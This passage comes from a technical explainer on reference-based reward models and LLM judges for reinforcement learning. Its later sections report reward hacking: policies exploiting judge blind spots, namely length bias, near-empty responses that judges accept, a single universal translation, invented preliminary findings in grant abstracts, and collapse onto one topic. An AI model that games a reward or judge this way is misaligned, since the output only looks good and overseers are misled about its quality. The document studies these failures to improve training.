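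A judge can recognise B as correct, which none of the word-matching methods can do reliably. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences, with GPT-4o writing the references. Average accuracy was:

- 72.3% with a simple prompt and no reference;
- 73.7% with a more detailed prompt and no reference;
- 74.0% and 74.8% with two earlier prompts that included the reference but gave little guidance on how to use it;
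- 79.1% with a prompt that told the judge to check facts against the reference and to discourage material that goes beyond it.

The paper's headline gain of 6.8 points is the difference between the first and last of these. The gain over the paper's own detailed prompt without a reference is 5.4 points.

Weak judges gained the most from references. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 71.8% to 79.4%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5-14B fell by about a point. All 11 judges were weaker than GPT-4o, so the references could contain information they lacked. Stronger judges improved with human-edited references, but that test covered a single set of deliberately misleading pairs, so it doesn't show how human references compare with model-written ones on ordinary queries.

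To test whether better judging produces better policies, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write references for 60,000 queries, for about $40. They fine-tuned two policies on these references. Each policy then wrote five responses to every query and judged all ten pairs of its responses, using the reference for that query. The best and worst responses to each query became a preference pair for DPO. In the table, AE is AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, and AH is Arena-Hard. ArmoRM is a trained reward model about the same size as the policies.

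| Training | Llama-3-8B, AE | Llama-3-8B, AH | Qwen2.5-7B, AE | Qwen2.5-7B, AH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no references | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO with the policy as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
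| Then DPO with the policy as judge, with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

After fine-tuning, the judge with the reference matched ArmoRM on Llama and beat it by two to three points on Qwen. It also beat both similarity measures by a wide margin (ROUGE, like BLEU, counts shared words). Most of its gain over fine-tuning did not depend on the reference, however. The judge added 12 to 16 points without the reference, and the reference added another two to six.

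Judging every pair took about 600,000 comparisons, while ArmoRM would need to score only the 300,000 responses. Using the prompted judge avoids training a reward model but takes more computation to label the data.

The reference helped a lot on coding and mathematics with both policies, but less on creative tasks with Qwen. On both benchmarks, GPT-4 models judged the policies' responses against responses from GPT-4, so the results may partly reflect the judges' stylistic preferences.

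Results with weaker references, written by GPT-4o-mini, are harder to interpret. The judge with a reference beat the judge without one by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and by 16.6 points on Arena-Hard. The two benchmarks test similar skills, so such a large difference suggests that neither figure is a dependable estimate.

### Using the policy's own probability

A policy can also supply the reward itself. It reasons about the query, and the developer then measures the probability it would give to the reference answer after that reasoning. With z for the reasoning and a₁ … aₘ for the reference's tokens, a simple version is

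r(x, z) = (1/m) Σₜ π( aₜ | x, z, a₁ … aₜ₋₁ )

Suppose one chain of reasoning calculates the air pressure at 2,000 m and another assumes altitude makes no difference. The policy should assign "93 °C" a much higher probability after the first, so training reinforces that reasoning. No judge or verifier has to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

This works less well when the reference is long. A policy that would have written B's explanation gives a low probability to "because air pressure is lower", even though the two explanations mean the same thing. In a full-page reference, most of the reward depends on whether the policy gives a high probability to the expert's phrasing. A poem is an extreme case, since even perfect reasoning about the request determines almost none of the words.

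Jiang and colleagues note that earlier tests of this idea used answers of only about ten words. In their own comparison on open-ended queries, RLPR, a likelihood reward, scored less than a point above supervised fine-tuning on the same number of references (27.5 against 26.7 for the smaller policy, and 36.7 against 36.3 for the larger). Each training step was also 6% slower with RLPR than with BLEU.

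### What training adds when the references are the same

ArmoRM and the 8-billion-parameter reward models were trained on other people's preference data. Comparing simpler methods with them shows whether those methods can match a general reward model, but not how well a reward model trained on the same references would have done.

Su and colleagues' comparison of two verifiers is closer to a fair test, because both received the known answer and only one had been trained for the task. The policy trained with that verifier scored about four points higher. In law, training on reference-based labels worked slightly better than using a prompted judge that saw the reference when the starting model was weaker, but worse when it was stronger. POLAR and RARO outperformed supervised fine-tuning on the same references on average, and RAL outperformed it on two of three tasks, but all three methods needed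 far more computation.

Li and colleagues found that training with PrefBERT improved their policies at open-ended writing, while training with untrained similarity measures made them worse. This conflicts with the results in which BLEU and BERTScore improved policies of similar size. The choice of queries and references may matter as much as the choice of measure.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* uses verifiable rewards to train a language model to judge the policy's own responses, then has the judge compare several responses at a time. Policies trained with this judge did better than those trained with prompted judges, including the much larger gpt-oss-120b, or with judges trained on other models' responses. Rule-based checkers are especially unreliable in advanced mathematics, where answers may be matrices or piecewise functions. In 168 cases where the rule-based Math-Verify and OpenAI's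 o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, o3 was right 94% of the time.

### Does the reward need the reference at all?

A judge that already knows enough may not need a reference. The reward in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* comes from a 26-billion-parameter language model, adapted to choose between options and give each a probability. It reads the query and the response, then estimates the probability p that the final answer is correct. The system asks the question with the options in both orders, averages the results and corrects the average with

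r = σ( 1.04 · log( p/(1 − p) ) − 0.56 )

An estimate of 0.8 becomes a reward of about 0.71. The researchers fitted the two constants to 1,024 responses from other models, already marked right or wrong. The fit therefore relied on labels from known answers, but the reward needs no labels for the queries used in training.

The table gives the share of MATH500 problems that the small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, solved after training. The hard set contains the 1,758 training problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts.

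| Reward | Trained on all 5,584 problems | Trained on the hard set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Prompted judge of similar size, also calibrated | 75.5% | – |
| Calibrated reward, no reference | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key, plus credit for correct early steps | – | 75.7% |

On the full set, the calibrated reward was as good as the answer key. Its lead over the ordinary prompted judge could be due to chance, so the adaptation may not be essential. The tests use known answers instead of a judge, so they are more independent than the chat benchmarks.

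On the hard set, the reference-free reward also included credit for correct early steps. Training with it finished 1.2 points behind training with the answer key, again within the margin of error. However, accuracy on the training problems was also lower near the end of the run, at 19.6% against 23.0%. The judge had also become overconfident, giving the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much weaker contrast than the answer key's 1 and 0.

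These results come from one run per reward, with one policy, in mathematics only. The judge is about 15 times the size of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and the researchers' employer built it. A judge that large can probably solve most of the problems the policy is learning from, which would explain why it doesn't need the answers. It wouldn't have this advantage over a policy of its own size.

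The judge's confidence was less reliable in some other subjects. When it gave an answer more than a 0.9 probability of being correct, the answer was correct 94% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 74% of the time on short programs. The researchers suggest that a model reading code without running it can miss an unusual input on which the program fails. A reference that includes the expected outputs would expose the error.

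## What does a reward model learn wrongly from its references?

A reference can correct a judge only if the reference is right. Answer keys contain errors, and so do the explanations that experts and language models write. A reward model can err even with a perfect reference. A verifier may misread the response, or a good response may differ from the only reference. A discriminator may learn to recognise who wrote the references instead of what makes them good. These faults exist before any policy trains on the reward.

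### Wrong references

MT-Bench, a popular test of chat models, includes references that GPT-4 wrote for its mathematics and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 of them and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 used the right formula but dropped a minus sign, so it got ½ · |3 − 3| = 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is ½ · |−3 − 3| = 3.

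To measure the harm from these errors, Krumdick and colleagues corrected the references and added 160 questions on business and finance, with references by human experts. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Analysts marked the 1,200 responses, counting a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the models then marked the responses as judges. Their agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 with a correct human-written reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. The 0.69 may be slightly too high, because the analysts saw the same references when marking.

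A wrong reference was therefore worse than none, mainly because it led the judges to reject correct responses. A completely unrelated reference did not have this effect, presumably because a judge can tell that unrelated text is no help but may mistake a solution with one sign error for a correct one.

Who wrote the reference mattered much less. GPT-4o's references worked about as well as the human ones once people had confirmed that they were correct. Checking model-written references may therefore be enough, and takes less time than the hour or so each new finance question required. However, judges given references they had written themselves became more lenient towards their own responses.

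In training, the harm from a wrong reference depends on whether the policy makes the same mistake. Suppose the key for the boiling-water query gave "39 °C", with the digits swapped. None of the four responses would match, so they would all score 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the query under GRPO. If the key gave "100 °C", only response C would match. Its advantage would be 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so training would reinforce the misconception and discourage both correct responses.

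A typing error in a reference rarely matches anything a policy writes, but a language model's error is more dangerous because another language model may well make it too. Such errors also limit what the reward can measure. If the model that wrote the references was right on 80% of queries, a policy that answered every query correctly would match only 80% of the references, while a policy that gave the same answers as that model, including the wrong ones, would match all of them.

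### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge with knowledge of the subject may detect a wrong reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify a faulty reference, disregard it and grade the response correctly. But when judges accepted a response that contradicted a wrong reference, it was usually because they mistakenly labeled the two as agreeing.

The same independence from the reference does harm when the reference is right and the judge is wrong. Without a reference, Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with the analysts was about 0.6 on questions it had answered correctly and no more than about 0.2 on the rest. With a correct human-written reference, its agreement was about 0.7 on both, so it mostly relied on the reference for questions it had answered wrongly. Phi-4, a smaller model, relied on the reference less for such questions. With the reference, its agreement was 0.67 on questions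 it could answer and below 0.6 on those it could not.

Having the judge write its own reference first helps little. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, this raised the judges' average accuracy by only one point over a simple prompt, which is within the margin of error. Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge's own reference helped only on questions that the judge could already answer.

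Developers therefore have to decide how firmly to tell a judge to follow the reference, which depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose that 3% of references are wrong, that the judge would be wrong on 20% of queries by itself, and that these errors are independent. Then only the judge is right on 0.03 × 0.8 = 2.4% of queries, and only the reference is right on 0.97 × 0.2 = 19.4%, so the judge should follow the reference. If the references are as poor as GPT-4's in MT-Bench, where 37.5% were faulty, only the judge is right on 30% of queries and only the reference on 12.5%, so the judge would do better to rely on its own answer.

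### The arithmetic of wrong verdicts

A verifier with a correct reference can still accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) associates false positives with language models used as judges and false negatives with rule-based checkers.

Accuracy may not show how much these mistakes matter, because their effect depends on how often the policy is right. For example, suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones, and it judges 1,000 responses to easier queries and 1,000 to harder ones. It is 90% accurate on both sets, but a larger share of the responses it accepts will be wrong on the harder set, where the policy is right less often.

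| | Easier queries | Harder queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right responses | 200 | 50 |
| Right responses accepted | 180 | 45 |
| Wrong responses accepted | 80 | 95 |
| Share of accepted responses that are right | 69% | 32% |

The verifier is 90% accurate on both sets, but on the harder queries two-thirds of the responses it accepts are wrong, because wrong responses outnumber right ones by 19 to 1. A developer who used the accepted responses as examples of correct work would collect mostly wrong answers.

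*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, measures the error rates of a judge that compares answers with an official one. People and the judge both marked GPT-4o's answers, and they agreed that 61.2% were correct and 27.1% were incorrect. The judge rejected another 10.8% that people considered correct and accepted 0.9% that they considered incorrect. It therefore rejected 15% of all the answers people considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered incorrect.

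Because 72% of GPT-4o's answers were right, nearly 99% of those the judge accepted were right. If the judge had the same error rates with a policy that was right only 5% of the time, about 58% of the answers it accepted would be right. A verifier that looks almost perfect on a strong model's answers can therefore label poorly for a weak policy, or for a strong policy on queries it rarely solves.

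### Random errors weaken the signal

Rewards can still point a policy in the right direction when most accepted responses are wrong. In the harder set above, any particular right response has a 90% chance of a reward and any particular wrong one has a 10% chance. With a for the false-positive rate, b for the false-negative rate and p for the share of the policy's responses that are right, the average reward is

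p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

This rises with p as long as a + b is below 1. At 1, right and wrong responses are equally likely to earn a reward, and above 1, wrong ones are more likely to. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes verifier errors with the same two rates and examines whether learning collapses beyond some level of noise. In this simple model it does, at a + b = 1, which is a high level of noise. A verifier that rejected 40% of right responses and accepted 40% of wrong ones would still be more likely to reward a right response than a wrong one.

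The errors do make learning slower. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of right responses exceeds that of wrong ones by

(1 − a − b) / √( q(1 − q) )

where q is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. When 20% of responses are right, this gap is 2.5 with a perfect verifier and 1.8 with the 90% one, which keeps 73% of the signal. When only 5% are right, the gap falls from 4.6 to 2.3, so half of the signal is lost.

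Random errors affect a trained reward model in much the same way. If it is trained on verdicts with these error rates, its best prediction is 0.9 for a response that is certainly right and 0.1 for one that is certainly wrong. The scores are too close together but in the right order, and more training data makes them more precise.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this by adding errors at chosen rates to the verdicts on a policy's programs. The table covers runs with equal rates of both errors and gives the policy's highest average score on the unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works.

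| False-negative and false-positive rates | Highest average score |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.892 |
| 15% | 0.899 |
| 30% | 0.869 |
| 40% | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0.781 |

With 15% errors the policy did as well as with 5%, and at 40% it lost only about four points. In the last row, with 50% errors, the verdicts were random, so the policy reached 0.781 with no information about which programs were correct. It may have been nearly that good before training, or it may have improved by avoiding a separate penalty for badly formatted output. Either way, the quality of the verdicts could affect only about 0.11 of the score. All the runs used one random seed, and reporting each run's highest score hides later declines.

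The experiment does not settle which kind of error is worse. Rejecting half of the right programs and accepting 5% of the wrong ones gave 0.896, while rejecting 5% of the right programs and accepting half of the wrong ones gave 0.878. The order reversed when the lower rate was 15%, where rejecting half of the right programs gave 0.860 and accepting half of the wrong ones gave 0.886. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* itself warns against drawing a general preference from such pairs. *Rate or Fate?* cites 2025 work in which an imbalance between the two kinds of error made policies collapse onto a few kinds of response.

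### Systematic errors redirect it

Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of response, rather than erring at random. The total error rate doesn't show this pattern.

Suppose that 5% of a policy's responses are right and another 5% all contain one particular wrong answer. The verifier accepts that answer every time, accepts 90% of the right responses and rejects everything else. Its false-positive rate is 5/95, or about 5%, half that of the verifier with random errors. Yet a policy that always gives that wrong answer would earn an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for a policy that is always right. A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to score the wrong answer above the right one, and more data would only reinforce this error. Any verifier that checks only the temperature would make the same kind of systematic error on Response D.

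Taking the majority or median verdict of several judges removes only the errors they make independently, and judges often fail on the same responses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 mistakes that a decision model, a model specialised in choosing between options, had made on HealthBench. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. The median verdict of the three judges also repeated 73 of 84 mistakes that a decision model had made with high confidence.

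On most of the data sets with graded scores, all four judges misjudged the same 17% to 32% of pairs. On one of them, ELLIPSE, they all misjudged the same 64%, so even a system that always picked the best judge for each pair would have been right only 36% of the time.

Results on the harder half of VerifyBench do not show that larger judges are generally more likely to accept wrong answers, although Yan and colleagues report seeing this when they built the set. Llama-3.1-8B misjudged 568 of the set's 1,000 responses. Only 291 of the responses were right, so at least 277 of its mistakes were failures to reject a wrong answer. The much larger gpt-oss-120b made only 121 mistakes in total. The observation may still hold for the five strong judges that Yan and colleagues used to select the set.

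### Right answers in the wrong form

Rule-based checkers systematically reject some correct answers, and these false negatives are well documented. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, then applied a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. It rejected 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required format. Two language models checked these responses against the reference, and both accepted the same 87,000 (38.5%). In a manual check of 200 of those, all but one were correct.

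Over 38% of the responses the rule rejected were right, though the paper's abstract describes this as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote about a million responses, so the rule wrongly rejected fewer than 9% of them. If nearly all the responses it accepted were right, the rule rejected roughly one right answer in ten, much like the verifier in the worked example. The two judges also found three problems whose reference answers were wrong.

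The most common cause of the mistakes was ordinary language in the reference or the response, followed by formatting, such as missing spaces, and notation, such as an interval in one text and an inequality in the other. In CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school mathematics problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

Xu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems, using the rule's verdicts as rewards, and had the judges re-mark every response. On average, the rule wrongly rejected about 20% of the responses at each step. Early in training, the rule found no right response for 50% of the queries, compared with 35% for the judges. The rule therefore wasted about 15% of the queries, on which the policy was just beginning to succeed.

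Xu and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that false negatives make each update change the policy less. A smaller change isn't necessarily worse, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

Strict rules also affect which queries developers use, because they often drop problems whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues found that policies trained only on problems with easily checked answers did poorly on the rest.

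Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks the responses the rule has rejected. It raised the share of problems solved by up to 10% on a benchmark they built from hard-to-check answers, where better checking should help most. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* also sends the rule's rejections to a small language model. It uses the results to estimate how often the rule rejects correct answers, then adjusts the policy's updates to compensate.

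Second opinions on rejected responses can only add acceptances, so their value depends on how many of those responses are right. Suppose the second model accepts 90% of the right responses it receives and 5% of the wrong ones. If 385 of 1,000 rejected responses are right, as in Xu and colleagues' data, it accepts 346 right responses and 31 wrong ones. On a hard query where only 5 in 1,000 are right, it accepts four or five right responses and about 50 wrong ones.

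### One reference among many good responses

Even when the reference is correct and the reward model reads it accurately, a good response can lose credit for taking another approach.

*Beyond Case Law* found a mild version of this. Its judge sometimes rejected an answer that agreed with the official one but was less specific, even though people accepted it. Instructions can also make a judge too strict about answers that say more than the reference. For example, the most accurate prompt in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* includes an instruction to discourage such additions. This is a reasonable way to limit padding, but a response that added a correct explanation of why pressure cookers work would also lose credit if the reference didn't mention them.

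A second prompt in the same work has the judge pick the response more similar to the reference, based only on meaning and style. It was nearly as accurate, at 77.7% against 79.1%. The gap may be small because each test item pairs a better response with a worse one, and the better one will often be closer to a good reference anyway. The tests do not show how the judge chooses between two equally good responses when only one takes the reference's approach.

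The benefit of a reference also varied by task. On a test of multi-turn conversations, the best prompt with a reference scored 76.7% and the best without one scored 76.5%. On a test of general instructions, the gap was more than five points.

A single reference also limits the quality that the reward can encourage. If the reward measures closeness to the reference, a better response scores lower than a copy because it must differ from the reference. A verifier that only accepts or rejects responses gives a better response the same reward as an adequate one. A discriminator can penalize the better response even more. If experts give an unusually careful explanation only 1% of the time because it takes too long to write, and the policy learns to give it 20% of the time, the ideal discriminator's score for that explanation is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 0.05.

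The ceiling matters most where policies are already close to the experts, as in GDPval, whose graders rated nearly half of the best model's outputs at least as good as the expert's work. Designers can raise it by having a judge compare each response with the reference and reward the policy when its response is better, as Damani and colleagues did with stories. The reward then depends on how the judge assesses quality as well as on the reference.

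Several references cover more of the good responses than one does. If 10% of experts take a certain approach, a single expert reference has a 10% chance of showing it, while five independent references have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of showing it at least once, and ten have a 65% chance. But if the reward model scores each response against its best match, each extra reference can also introduce an error. If 5% of references are wrong, a set of five has a 23% chance of including at least one wrong reference.

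Extra references have helped only modestly in practice. In Chang and colleagues' test, using five references instead of one from a strong model raised BLEU's agreement with users' choices by about two points at most. BLEU depends on exact wording, so it should gain more from extra references than most measures do, and a judge that can recognise a paraphrase might gain even less. However, BLEU's remaining mistakes may have had little to do with alternative answers.

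### Learning the source instead of the quality

Some reward models train on pairs in which the preferred response is always a reference and the rejected one is always a language model's output. Like a discriminator, such a reward model may be able to rank every training pair correctly from length, formatting or phrasing alone.

If a reward model has learned only to recognise which source a response came from, pairwise accuracy won't reveal the problem when the test pairs come from the same two sources as the training pairs. But GRPO requires the reward model to compare responses by the same policy, and recognising the source does little to show which of those is better.

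The simplest precaution is to remove cues automatically where possible. In their experiments with abstracts, Bou and colleagues put each text on a single line and collapsed repeated spaces before the judge read it, so that the judge could not identify the source from paragraph breaks. Length and phrasing are much harder to standardise without changing the content.

Another remedy is to use good responses to other queries as bad examples. A physics teacher's explanation of why the sky is blue is well written, but it is a bad response to the boiling-water query. Developers can obtain such examples for nothing by shuffling the references they already have. Suppose they train on equal numbers of three kinds of pair:

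| Preferred response | Rejected response | Accuracy from recognising experts' style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference for this query | Policy's response to this query | 100% |
| Reference for this query | Reference for another query | 50% |
| Policy's response to this query | Reference for another query | 0% |

A reward model that recognised only the experts' style would average 50%, no better than guessing, so training encourages it to use the query. The last row contributes most to this because favouring that style there gives the wrong answer.

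However, the mixture creates an easier shortcut, which is to check only whether the response is on topic. A reward model that did this would get the last two rows right and guess on the first, for an average of 83%. An explanation of blue skies cannot teach it that "colder air" is a false reason for water to boil at 93 °C, so it needs wrong responses on the same topic, such as the corrupted references that Fanconi and colleagues used.

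Shuffled references are also useful for testing judges. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has three judges mark each essay with the reference solution in view and takes the median of their scores. They also mark three controls for each case: its own reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gave a high mark to the solution to another case would be rewarding legal style.

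### Grant abstracts that resemble the real ones

In their largest experiment, Bou and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to write abstracts for grant proposals, given only each proposal's title. They used RAL, so the only reward was resemblance to the references, measured as a judge's probability that an answer is a reference. The references were about 20,000 abstracts of grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and the judge was Qwen3-235B-A22B.

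Evaluators then saw a title with one real and one generated abstract, and had to pick the generated one. The fooling rate is how often they picked the real abstract by mistake, so 50% means they could not tell the two apart. The human evaluators had, or were studying for, a PhD in a biomedical field. The other evaluators were five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Writer of the generated abstract | Human experts fooled | Model judges fooled |
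| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44% | 4% or less |
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

RAL clearly made the abstracts harder for the model judges to detect. Fine-tuning the same policy on the references did not, and its abstracts fooled the judges 4% of the time. The evidence from the human experts is weaker because the 55% has a margin of error of nine points and the 44% probably has a similar one, so the difference could be due to chance. The model judges may have detected subtle differences that the experts missed, but Bou and colleagues did not test what those differences were.

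The fooling rate is also a doubtful measure of quality. Before any training, Qwen3-32B fooled the experts more often than three much stronger models. It probably didn't write better science than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The stronger models may have had a more recognisable style or written abstracts more polished than real ones.

As training went on, the policy's abstracts increasingly included hypotheses based on preliminary findings, aims for testing them, and experiments to rule out other explanations. Bou and colleagues describe this as a more coherent scientific argument. But the policy had only the title, so it had no preliminary findings to draw on.

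In an abstract for a proposal on treating acute kidney injury with antioxidant nanoparticles, it claimed that the treatment had worked better in preliminary mouse studies than bardoxolone methyl, a drug in clinical development. The real proposal was about particles made from tellurium and caffeic acid. In another abstract, on ageing stem cells in bone marrow, it claimed to have discovered that a protein called Zfp335 was critical to young cells. Both abstracts fooled all five model judges and most of the experts who read them.

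The reward encouraged the policy to invent preliminary findings. Real abstracts often report them, so an abstract without any looks less like a reference. In a real proposal, these findings are valuable because they are evidence that the idea might work. Invented findings provide no such evidence, but the judge read only the title and abstract, so it couldn't tell whether anyone had done the experiments.

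Bou and colleagues propose giving the policy real research results to write from and showing the same results to the judge. The judge could then compare each claim with the results and give a low score to an abstract that misreported them. But training would do little to teach the judge that comparison if length or phrasing were already enough to identify the policy's abstracts.

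## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model?

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model scores responses that have already been collected. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce more high-scoring responses, including any that the reward model overrates. The policy can therefore produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training or test data.

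Suppose that 10% of a policy's responses are good explanations like A, which score 1.5, and one in a million is a meaningless text that the reward model wrongly scores 3. A test of 10,000 pairs has only a 2% chance of including such a text, and best-of-4 sampling will almost never produce one. But the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). With β at 0.1, this factor is e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) times as large for the meaningless texts as for the good explanations, so the best policy produces the meaningless texts about 33 times as often. With β at 0.2, it produces them only about 2% as often, but the larger penalty also limits how much the policy can learn from correct scores.

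GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, so the policy might never encounter an isolated error of this kind. Errors that the policy can reach in small steps are more dangerous. If a reward model slightly overrates length, each response that is a little longer than the last gets a little more reward, and the policy can end up writing 1,000-word answers that it would never have written at the start.

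In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised a policy against one reward model and scored it with a second, "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality. According to the summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), optimising against the first model beyond a certain point lowered the gold score, an effect researchers call over-optimisation. Several experiments show that adding a reference often doesn't prevent this, even though it gives the reward model something fixed to compare with.

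### One translation for every reference

Machine translation provides an early test because its developers have long had a reference translation for each sentence. BLEURT is a learned metric that predicts how people would rate a translation, given a reference. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used it and five other metrics as rewards. They trained translation models on references in the ordinary way, in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then fine-tuned each model to raise the average score of 12 candidate translations per sentence, weighted by the candidates' probabilities.

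In English-to-German translation, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU, which counts shared words, fell to zero. The model had learned to translate unrelated sentences as a clumsy German hotel review that praises the location and the staff. This review scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." The review and a copy that differed by one capital letter accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.

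BLEURT was given the correct translation every time, so providing a reference does not ensure that the score depends on it. The training data contained many similar hotel reviews, which made the sentence easy for the translation model to produce. Yan, Wang and colleagues suspect that BLEURT failed to penalise the sentence because its own training data came from related sources. They did not test this by retraining BLEURT on other data.

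The failure also depended on the direction of translation. Optimising BLEURT did similar damage in English-to-Chinese translation, but for translations into English the other metrics stayed steady or improved. Optimising BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, failed in every direction. One model trained on it translated many German sentences as "Mallorca!" repeated many times. COMET and UniTE, two other learned metrics, produced no such collapse, though BLEU fell when they were the reward. One version of UniTE takes only the translation and the reference as input, as BLEURT does, so the choice of inputs cannot explain why the two metrics gave different results.

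Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges given a known answer have also accepted responses with almost no content. To fix this, they added 20,000 such responses, labelled as wrong, to the 160,000 judgments that Su and colleagues had collected, and trained two new verifiers on the combined data. False acceptances fell to almost zero on most tests, and the smaller verifier still agreed closely with human markers (kappa of 0.90), so it had not simply become stricter about everything.

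The larger verifier, with 32 billion parameters, still accepted up to about 5% of the near-empty responses on one set of general questions, which may be too many for reinforcement learning. If a policy solves only 1% of a set of hard queries, a near-empty response that passes 5% of the time gets five times as much reward on average as a real attempt. The added examples also address only a weakness that somebody has already found, and the policy may find another.

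### Scoring against a fixed reference

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter chatbot to respond with empathy. They fine-tuned two reward models on the same preference pairs. One, WorldPM-72B, gives each response a numerical score. The other, a 32-billion-parameter judge, reasons in writing about whether a response is better than a reference.

WorldPM was the worse reward for training the policy, although it was more accurate than the judge on the test pairs (98.0% against 93.3%) and on pairs with responses from an unfamiliar model (78.3% against 69.0%). The judge's test was stricter, since it had to choose correctly with the responses in both orders. Within a few steps of training on WorldPM's scores, the policy's responses grew to the maximum length. The preferred responses in the training pairs had usually been longer than the rejected ones, and WorldPM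 had learned to overrate length. With the judge, the reward rose steadily and the responses did not reach the maximum length.

The two runs differed in several ways, so Zhang and colleagues also varied how they used WorldPM. One version used WorldPM's score for the policy's response as the reward, and the other used the predicted probability that the response would beat a fixed, high-quality reference. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples without the reference and about 4,000 with it. These are readings from training curves, so the exact delay is uncertain, but the reference clearly did not prevent reward hacking.

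A likely reason is that the comparison leaves the order of the responses unchanged. If WorldPM scores each text separately, the probability of beating the reference is

σ( r(x, y) − r(x, reference) )

The second term is the same for every response to the query, so a long response that outscored a short one before still does, and the policy still gains by writing more. The σ function only shrinks the advantage of scoring far above the reference. A lead of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998, so four extra points of score add 0.12 to the reward.

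Turning the probability into a win or loss delayed the hacking further. A response then gains nothing from winning by a wider margin, but the training signal also disappears once every response in a group beats the reference. A stronger reference would restore the signal, if the developer can get one.

A second pair of reward models in the same work makes test accuracy look even less dependable. Each model classified replies as coming from a person or a machine. One took only the reply as input, and the other also took the conversation before it.

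| Judge | Ordinary test | Hard examples | As a reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the reply alone | 90.8% | 90.6% | Severe reward hacking |
| Also reads the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | Usable |

The hard examples were strange outputs that had fooled earlier judges during training. The judge that read only the reply handled them far better, but it could not assess whether a reply made sense in the conversation. The policy learned to write replies that sounded natural but did not make sense in context. A test built from earlier reward hacking therefore failed to predict the next instance of it.

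### A frozen judge and 125 abstracts about oysters

Bou and colleagues compared a fixed judge with RAL's judge, which keeps training alongside the policy. The policy, Qwen3-8B, had to write a plausible research abstract without being given a title or any hint about the subject. All 5,000 references were medical or biomedical abstracts.

The fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, read one generated abstract and one real abstract chosen at random. The policy received a reward of 1 if Haiku mistook the generated abstract for the real one. Haiku's prompt stated that the real abstracts were medical or biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily over 2,000 steps. By the end, 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a subject outside the intended field. Their wording varied, so a check for exact duplicates would have missed the collapse.

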